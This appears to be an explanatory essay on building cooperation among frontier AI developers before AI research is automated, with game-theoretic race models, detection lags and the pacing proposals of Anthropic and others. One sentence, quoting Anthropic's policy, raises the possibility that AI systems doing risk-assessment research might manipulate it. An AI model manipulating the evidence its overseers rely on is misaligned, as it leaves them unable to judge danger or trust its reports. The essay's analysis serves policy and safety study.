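# Building cooperation on AI before the period of highest risk

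## What early cooperation on AI means and why its timing matters

Early cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) means the agreements, contacts and shared tools that AI developers and governments set up before AI systems become most dangerous, so that rivals can slow down or act together when they need to. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI systems. People who work on AI policy call these companies, and any similar state projects, frontier developers. Frontier developers compete for customers, investors and staff. This competition is a race when each developer gains by moving faster than its rivals, even if doing so reduces safety.

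Rivals seldom agree quickly, so what they can do in an emergency depends on the coordination capacity they already have, meaning the trust, contacts, rules, legal permissions and checking tools that let them agree and act together quickly. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that adversaries can verify restraint in a complex technology. They add that such regimes took decades to build and that AI will not allow that much time.

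### The period of highest risk

The period of highest risk is the part of AI development when a mistake, misuse or conflict is most likely to cause irreversible harm. Many people in the field expect it around the automation of AI research, when AI systems do most of the work of designing and training their successors. Full automation, in which no human needs to take part, is called recursive self-improvement.

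The most obvious reason to cooperate early is speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that under some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate would happen within months. Legislation, safety testing and diplomacy would get no faster. Automation could also make the evidence people need to judge the danger unreliable. Anthropic warns in its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments, and analysts would have to allow for the possibility that those systems had manipulated it. Rivalry would also intensify. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that extremely rapid development would probably widen the gaps in capabilities between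 one developer and the next over time.

This placement is a judgement, and there are reasons to doubt it. AI does not need to automate research to help with biological weapons, for which Anthropic keeps separate thresholds, so some irreversible harm could come earlier. Automation may also stall for lack of chips, energy or research judgement, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic's researchers tested that skill on 129 moments when a human researcher had gone off course. They asked models for a better next step, and a separate model that knew how each session ended compared the answers. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, the models beat it only about 20% of the time. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported outside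 observers' doubts about how close self-improvement is.

### How near automated AI research is

The most detailed outside evidence covers a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The assessment team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount.

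The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the recent growth look steeper than it was.

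METR tentatively estimated that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Readers must take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. Any agreement on pace will face the same difficulty, because the facts that show how fast a developer is moving are often facts its rivals could use. Measurement is a problem even without secrecy, since a METR study of public models, *AI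 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this development. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubled rate of progress that plausibly owes much to automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At the doubled rate, two years' progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

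On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic had warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had happened before. The filing does not specify which future models the company means or when it expects them.

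Even people with access to the data disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July to be low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed it, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

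This lag matters more for planning cooperation than the exact multiple does. By the time a benchmark trend reveals a doubling, developers have already done the research that produced it, so an agreement that waits for a measured doubling would start late. Forecasts also leave little margin. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Benjamin Todd, in an extrapolation that Mowshowitz reproduces, finds near-full automation at Anthropic plausible by the end of 2027. Both forecasts assume that present trends continue. At least one forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, recently underestimated the speed-up, which he had expected to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

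### Forms of cooperation, from least to most demanding

Rivals can cooperate on safety while still competing. Forms of cooperation differ in what each party gives up and how much it must know about the others.

Sharing safety findings is the least demanding form of cooperation, because a developer that tells others about a flaw or a safeguard loses little if nobody does the same in return. Testing each other's models is more demanding, since each developer lets a competitor search its product for faults. Common standards are more demanding still, because every developer accepts the same tests or safeguards before release, including some it would not have chosen.

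A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event occurs or if others do the same. Anthropic has published several. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has committed to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, and delay development and deployment until it can. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a condition is met. The usefulness of such commitments is therefore limited by how much the parties know about one another.

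Pacing means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match, without stopping it. A pause is a temporary halt to training or deploying more capable models. A developer that does either may lose revenue and its lead, and neither is easy to organise with present tools, as 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 call for pacing. In a joint project, developers or states pool staff, computing power or models and give up some separate control over them. A verified treaty legally binds governments and includes verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. According to Anthropic, a credible pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each with proof that the others have stopped. It would also need agreed terms on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and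 who decides disputes.

The order is rough. A narrow treaty on warning messages could ask less of its parties than a broad joint project.

### Why developers who want safety may still rush

Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each party follows its own interest and all end up with a worse result for themselves than they could have reached together. Every company may prefer careful development and still cut corners for fear that others will reach the market first. Two simple games show how this can happen. In both, developers A and B choose at the same time whether to take care or to rush. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers are only illustrative.

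In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing pays best whatever the other side does:

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 5 by rushing and 4 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by taking care. B reasons the same way, so both rush and each gets 2. This is the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Promises do not help, because each side would gain by breaking them. The payoffs have to change, for instance through penalties.

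In a stag hunt, which takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, each developer takes care if it is sure the other will. The payoffs differ from those above only in the reward for rushing alone, which falls from 5 to 3:

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now there are two equilibria, one where both developers take care and one where both rush. Which one they reach depends on how confident each is that the other will take care. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking care. A then gets an average of 4*p* by taking care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, by rushing, so taking care is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two developers who both want safety will both rush if each thinks the other is 60% likely to take care.

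It is hard to tell from developers' statements whether AI development is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so, which fits a stag hunt. But it also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead, and that fits a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to say it would cooperate if others did. Much depends on how large the advantage of being first is. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers. Their analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they present it as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Formal race models extend this analysis by adding more developers and uncertainty about who is ahead.

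The same paper names five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one term in the stag-hunt calculation. The examples below are adapted from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper.

| Factor | What it changes | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The probability *p* that the other side takes care | A developer discloses how much it spends on safety, and an outside assessor confirms the figure |
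| Shared upside | The payoff when both take care (4) | Developers agree on safety tests early, and all of them suffer fewer failures and less misuse |
| Low exposure | The payoff for taking care alone (0) | A government admits only models that meet a safety standard, so a rival that skips it wins no customers there |
| Low advantage | The payoff for rushing alone (3) | Researchers make safeguards cheap and quick to add, so leaving them out saves little time |
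| Shared downside | The payoff when both rush (2) | Developers come to see that one company's accident would destroy public trust in all of them |

In this stag hunt, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of taking care lowers the confidence a developer needs from two-thirds to one-half. The two developers, who are each 60% confident, would then take care.

These payoffs will probably shift as automated research approaches. If a lead begins to compound, the payoff for rushing alone will rise, and a stag hunt could turn into a prisoner's dilemma. The case for seeking cooperation early rests on this possibility. If the danger of a joint rush becomes clearer, the payoff for rushing together will fall, and it will be easier to agree to be careful, which is the case for waiting.

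### Effort at the margin

Advocates, funders and officials decide where to put their next month of work, not whether the world cooperates. Pushing at the margin means judging what one more unit of effort would change, given what others already do. In the stag hunt above, raising each developer's confidence from 65% to 70% changes both developers' decisions, but raising it from 55% to 60% changes neither. More than a thousand AI company employees have already asked the US government to support tools for pacing, so another open letter may add little, while an engineer who builds one of those tools may add a lot. Extra effort can also do harm. Anthropic argues that if it persuades only the most careful developers to stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

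Anyone working on cooperation must therefore decide when to push for it, which forms to avoid because they could raise risk, and what to build first. There is no direct evidence on these questions, since no developer or government has yet lived through the period of highest risk. The indirect evidence comes from formal models, reasoned argument, experiments with people, earlier dangerous technologies, the conduct of AI companies and governments so far, and trials of tools for checking compliance. All of it differs from the real case in some way. For example, volunteers in a laboratory play for small sums, a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that kept a promise when it had little to lose may not keep it when it has much more to lose.

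## What models of an AI race say about slowing down together

Whether AI development is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on payoffs that nobody can observe directly. Formal models derive those payoffs from quantities that people can at least debate, such as how fast profits grow with capability, how dangerous the technology is and how quickly safety research advances. Nobody has fitted these models to data on AI companies, so their numbers are only illustrative, but the models help identify which quantities determine whether rivals can slow down together.

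### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team makes a single decision. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

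A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At this value, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as raising its capability by half of the full range.

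| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams predictably raise the danger, but information has a more surprising effect. When every team knows all the capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger is greatest when the top two teams are close. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner takes only a fifth of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams can be careful and weak ones take risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, even its own, cannot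 tell whether taking risks would help it.

There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak winner becomes less likely. If enmity and μ are both low, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, an effect their model leaves out.

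### When sanctions help

In the model of Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, the race lasts many rounds. Developers choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions, and over time they copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a disaster. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the results depend on where the probability of disaster lies:

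- Above 0.78, safe development wins without any outside help.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would do better if all were safe, but they drift towards unsafe development.
- Below 0.33, unsafe development is both what developers choose and what pays best for them as a group.

Sanctions in this model slow down an unsafe developer, but also slow whoever imposes them. They reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle range of risk, even when they are not very efficient. When the risk is below 0.33, efficient sanctions suppress development that is beneficial in the model, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They recommend rewarding safe developers when the level of risk is unknown, because rewards do not have this drawback.

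The warning about over-regulation depends heavily on who bears the loss. In this model, a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk, so a technology with a 30% chance of disaster can still count as worth rushing. If the disaster also harmed competitors and the public, sanctions would be justified at lower levels of risk.

Copying a rival's last move does not help in this model either. A developer that starts out safe and then does this still loses the whole prize to an unsafe rival, because a one-round head start is enough to win. Rivals who watch each other can cooperate only if they have time to respond before the race is decided.

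### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race of that kind. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each sees what the other does. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time.

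The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard λ is the rate at which this happens. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster within one time unit is 59%. Firms are pacing when they move along the threshold at speed *g*, which keeps them out of danger.

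Three more quantities describe the firms' interests:

- α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than α, so both firms earn more when both advance equally.
- *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values later profits than present ones.

The hazard may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. To compare different patterns of risk, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual pattern. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard is equal to it.

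### Three regions

Suppose the firms are level and on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk, and each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current profit per unit of time. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them, so each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times that current profit.

Racing together is worth more to the firms than pacing together when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get from racing. Below this cutoff, no promise or threat can keep them pacing permanently, because a firm that races whatever its rival does gets at least the value of joint racing.

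The upper cutoff concerns a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader briefly slows to match the threshold's speed, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth in its profits and avoids the hazard. When the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the leader is better off slowing down briefly even though the rival keeps racing, so all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

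| Effective hazard | Range in the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

At a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 (1/2.5) and racing is worth 0.345 (1/2.9). Both firms would be better off if both paced, but racing is also an equilibrium because neither firm can make the other pace.

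In one of the paper's examples, a firm on the threshold has a lead of 0.1. It slows to the threshold's speed, and its rival catches up after 0.2 time units. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the leader's future is worth 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would have had by racing throughout. If the rival slows down too once the firms are level, the leader's future is worth 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival has more than about a 17% chance of reciprocating. This low figure depends on the lead being small and on both firms seeing each other's moves immediately.

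The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so it grows with the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits. Fiercer rivalry in this sense lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible, because when both firms race, each cancels out more of the other's gain. It does not lower the hazard at which racing stops being an equilibrium.

### The cost of starting late

These results assume that the firms begin on the threshold. If the frontier is already above it, a joint pause leaves the firms exposed to the hazard, with no profit growth, until safety catches up. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms would rather race than pause for longer than 0.12 time units. If they cross the threshold at full speed, they have 0.12 time units before the pause needed for safety to catch up becomes too long to be worth it. Their profits in a joint race would take almost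 six times that long to double.

A large lead also makes it harder to slow down together. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up before the two pace together. In the example, a leader on the threshold does this only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead, it prefers to keep racing, even if it is certain the rival would later reciprocate.

Automated AI research could move the cutoffs. The paper fixes the top development speed at 1. Suppose automation raises it to 2 while safety still advances at 0.5. The extra growth from racing then triples, which raises the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 1.5. A hazard of 0.9, which used to allow pacing, would leave racing as the only equilibrium. Even if safety progress also doubled, the lower cutoff would be 1, still above the hazard. Pacing would remain an equilibrium only if the hazard also rose, which it might, since faster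 development takes the frontier further above the threshold.

This is the model's strongest support for early cooperation. Firms that are roughly level and close to what safety research can handle have reason to keep an agreement that they would reject later. The direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers, because the example's firms are extremely impatient, valuing a dollar one time unit away at five cents. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 would raise the longest worthwhile pause from 0.12 to 0.28 time units.

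### How long cheating can stay hidden

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create risk or become visible to the rival, so a firm that breaks a pacing agreement has a head start before the rival can respond.

Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with both firms pacing, and otherwise it races forever. A firm gains by cheating if the value of cheating, *B*(*L*), exceeds the value of pacing.

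1. For the first *L* time units after the cheater's faster models come out, the rival's deployed models still advance at 0.5. The cheater's profits grow at α − β*g* = 1.5. The discount rate and the hazard add up to 3.9, so the value of each moment's profit falls at a net rate of 2.4. This period is worth (1 − exp(−2.4*L*))/2.4, where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*.
2. After that, both firms race. The net rate is then 2.9, and this period is worth exp(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

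Together they give

*B*(*L*) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 exp(−2.4*L*).

Cheating is worth 0.345, the same as joint racing, if the rival notices at once (*L* = 0), and 0.417 if the rival never notices. Pacing is worth 0.400. The value of cheating, *B*(*L*), reaches 0.400 when exp(−2.4*L*) is 0.232, at a lag of about 0.61 time units, and the agreement fails if the lag is longer. A firm that cheats for 0.61 time units builds a lead of 0.30, and its profits are then 36% higher than they would be if its rival were equally capable.

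The same formula gives the longest tolerable lag at other hazards:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing (time units) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Firms that are only just worried enough to slow down together need to detect a rival racing ahead almost immediately, while firms that fear disaster more can tolerate slower checks. If a firm's fear of disaster is above the upper cutoff, it does not want to race ahead alone even if its rival would never find out.

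The lag also determines which of the two simple games the firms are playing. With a short lag, each wants to pace if the other does, as in a stag hunt. With a lag above 0.61, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing while the other paces, although both would still prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Faster detection can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without changing either firm's goals. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting access inside a company, could speed up detection by reporting internal progress before deployment.

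The limit of 0.61 depends too much on assumptions about profit growth and the discount rate to be converted into months and used as a standard for inspections. If joint racing doubled profits every year, the limit would be between ten and eleven months, but halving the discount rate would more than double it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) examines a related race in which a firm that stops can never restart. In its example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average detection lag exceeds 15 time units, long enough for profits to double more than five times. Slower detection makes restraint harder in both papers, but the tolerable delay varies greatly with the assumptions.

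The lag in the September paper may also make cooperation look easier than it would be in reality. In the paper, hidden models have no effect until they are deployed. A real developer could use a hidden model to speed up its own research, which would increase the reward for cheating, and the model could cause harm before anyone outside knew it existed.

### What advocates can change

In the middle region, developers already prefer to pace together, but they don't if they expect their rivals not to. Advocacy can work by changing those expectations. A public commitment or a visible first step is useful if it makes each developer more confident that the others will follow. A private assurance to one developer does less, since that developer must also believe its rivals expect restraint. The model does not predict which of the two equilibria real people would settle on.

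Below the lower cutoff, such appeals are not enough, because each developer earns more from joint racing than from joint pacing. Even complete trust would not make them slow down. Advocates would have to change the underlying quantities instead. Liability for damage would raise the developer's cost from a disaster. Faster safety research would raise *g* and lower both cutoffs. A tax or licence condition could reduce a developer's gain from each further step in capability.

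Above the upper cutoff, developers need less persuasion to slow down, but they can still fail to do so. Fudenberg and Koh find that when development is hidden, joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag. This weaker kind of equilibrium requires only that neither firm can gain by changing its plan at the outset. An agreed time to start pacing could therefore still help.

It is unclear which region today's developers are in. *Racing to Ruin* opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if all competitors were certain to join, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both were sincere, they think the danger is above the lower cutoff, because a developer that cares only about profit would not want a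 joint pause below it. They may also have been thinking of harm to the public, which firms in the model ignore.

### Why information can help or harm

Knowledge about rivals makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* but sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, partly because of timing. Teams in the first model decide once. If a team learns that a rival is close behind, it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race and that nobody can respond afterwards. Firms in the second model decide continuously. A firm that can see its rival's progress knows whether the rival is still holding back, and knows that the rival would notice cheating.

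The two models also differ on close rivals. In the single-decision model, close rivals are the most dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety is enough to win. In the continuous race, rivals find it easiest to slow down together when they are level, and a large lead makes this harder.

Part of the older result comes from the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume instead that a higher score raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In their illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until small leads become quite decisive. The two are equally safe when a score advantage of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. If AI research is less predictable than that, public knowledge reduces risk even when each side decides only once.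 In all their cases, however, the race is at least as safe when states do not know even their own capabilities.

Faster detection can also backfire when firms doubt each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops. If news travels quickly, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may wait and neither may stop. In one of the paper's examples, each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together is an equilibrium if news takes more than about 2.3 time units on average to arrive. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 time units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it arrives even faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In that example, a range of delays that makes disaster unavoidable exists only when the chance is between roughly 7% and 12%. Firms that trust each other more than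 that can only gain from faster detection.

Transparency rules should therefore focus on developers' conduct. A detailed comparison of two developers' capabilities could show each how close the other is and push both to hurry. An evaluator could instead confirm that both have kept to an agreed rate, without publishing their scores. This would give each developer the assurance it needs to hold back, while revealing less of the information about capabilities that drives the older result.

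### How far the assumptions can be trusted

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms. Restraint should be harder with more, because the most advanced firm sets the hazard for everyone and a single holdout is enough to keep it high. However, *Racing to Ruin* gives an upper limit on how far the race goes that holds for any number of firms, if every firm sees immediately when another stops. Each firm knows that the others will see it stop, and once all the others have stopped, the last firm prefers to stop as well. The paper does not extend this result to delayed detection.

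Other work gives less reason for optimism. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed and raises existential risk. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, claims that many developers could sustain cooperation through audits and sanctions, but the paper only sketches its proofs. It also uses a theorem that requires perfect monitoring, but the audits it describes miss a fifth of violations.

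Assuming that safety progresses at a fixed speed is a more serious simplification, because the results are sensitive to that speed, *g*. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If *g* falls below 0.1, racing is the only equilibrium. Developers influence this speed when they divide staff and computing power between capability and safety, as the firms do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. A pause could free resources for safety, but it could also slow safety research that needs more advanced models to study. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold.

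The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and where the threshold lies. Real developers disagree about both, and in this model cooperation depends most on the least worried one. If one firm in the example believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4, the second firm values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it will not keep an agreement, however worried its rival is. Evidence that persuades the most sceptical developer can therefore help cooperation more than evidence that further alarms a cautious one.

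More danger does not always favour restraint, either. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a pause eventually removes the danger because safety catches up. *Racing to Ruin* considers a case in which the danger persists forever after firms stop. Their restraint then depends on how quickly further development adds to the risk. A high but constant risk gives them no reason to stop, since they face it either way and have less of a future to protect.

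Finally, the firms care only about their own profits. At a hazard of 0.4, joint racing brings a 33% chance of disaster within one time unit, and both firms still prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took any of the harm to society into account. At a hazard of 0.4, pacing and racing would be worth the same to the firms if each counted the harm to others as equal to a tenth of its profit per time unit when the disaster strikes. At a hazard of 0.2, each would have to count six times as much harm.

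## Arguments for pushing early and for waiting

In formal models of an AI race, rivals slow down together most easily when they are evenly matched and the danger has only just begun, which favours early effort. Most of the dispute about timing concerns three things these models leave out: how long institutions take to build, how the public remembers earlier warnings, and what researchers would do with the time they gained.

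### Bargaining before a leader emerges

Companies judge a rule partly by how it affects their own position. Suppose a pacing rule costs whoever is ahead 3 units of profit, gives whoever is behind 1, and adds safety worth 2 to each. The leader loses 1 overall and the follower gains 3. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of leading expects to gain 1, so it accepts the rule. Once it is more than 75% sure of leading, it refuses. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", and argued that people who choose rules without knowing their own future place will choose fair ones.

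Developers already know something about who is ahead, and this has led to suspicion about motives. After Anthropic called in June 2026 for an option to slow down, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) noted that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) wrote that a developer that is behind might trigger a pause to catch up, and one that is ahead might trigger it dishonestly to hold rivals back. Still, nobody knows who will lead once AI systems do most AI research, so developers can still bargain under some uncertainty about their future positions. That uncertainty will shrink if automation widens the gaps between developers, as Askell and colleagues expected.

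### Work that needs a head start

The philosopher Toby Ord examined the timing question in general terms in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Specific research done too soon could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

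Four effects favour starting early:

- **Course setting:** a change of direction does more good the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement:** skills and political influence, once gained, remain useful for years.
- **Growth:** an hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some work consists of stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

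By this reasoning, people should build trust, contacts and legal permissions early, because these are useful whatever the danger turns out to be, and can leave detailed limits on particular AI systems until later. But Ord relied on a survey whose median forecast for roughly human-level AI was 2040, which left decades for the detailed work. If near-full automation of AI research is plausible by the end of 2027, little time remains for either kind of work. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can pin down the date, and that people should take this uncertainty seriously when choosing their mix of work.

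Having to complete steps one after another matters most for international agreements. In *AI pause* (2026), Katja Grace argues that developers and governments cannot stop the moment they decide to, and that AI will keep getting more dangerous while they try. A commenter on the post listed the likely stages: win support, work out details such as how to track chips, negotiate, negotiate again when the first round fails, and then wait perhaps two years for the agreed start. Another commenter replied that the US government could order the big American developers to stop and settle the details later. That would be much faster, but it would not bind China.

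The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for pacing tools because of this need for preparation. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz stresses this difference between gaining the ability to set the pace later and halting development now. He quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who sees "little to lose, and much to gain" from having that ability. Hammond may underrate the risk, since whoever controls such a tool could misuse it, but a government can build one without deciding when to use it.

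### How early habits become defaults

In a 2023 survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. OpenAI had already given ARC Evals, which later became METR, early access to GPT-4 for testing, and Anthropic had done the same with two Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators such as METR. The earlier testing probably made this step easier, because both sides had practice.

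The same history shows that early practices can suit later technology poorly. The first outside tests examined finished models before release. Amodei now wants evaluators to examine training processes as well, since a model can cause harm before the public uses it.

### What an early push can cost

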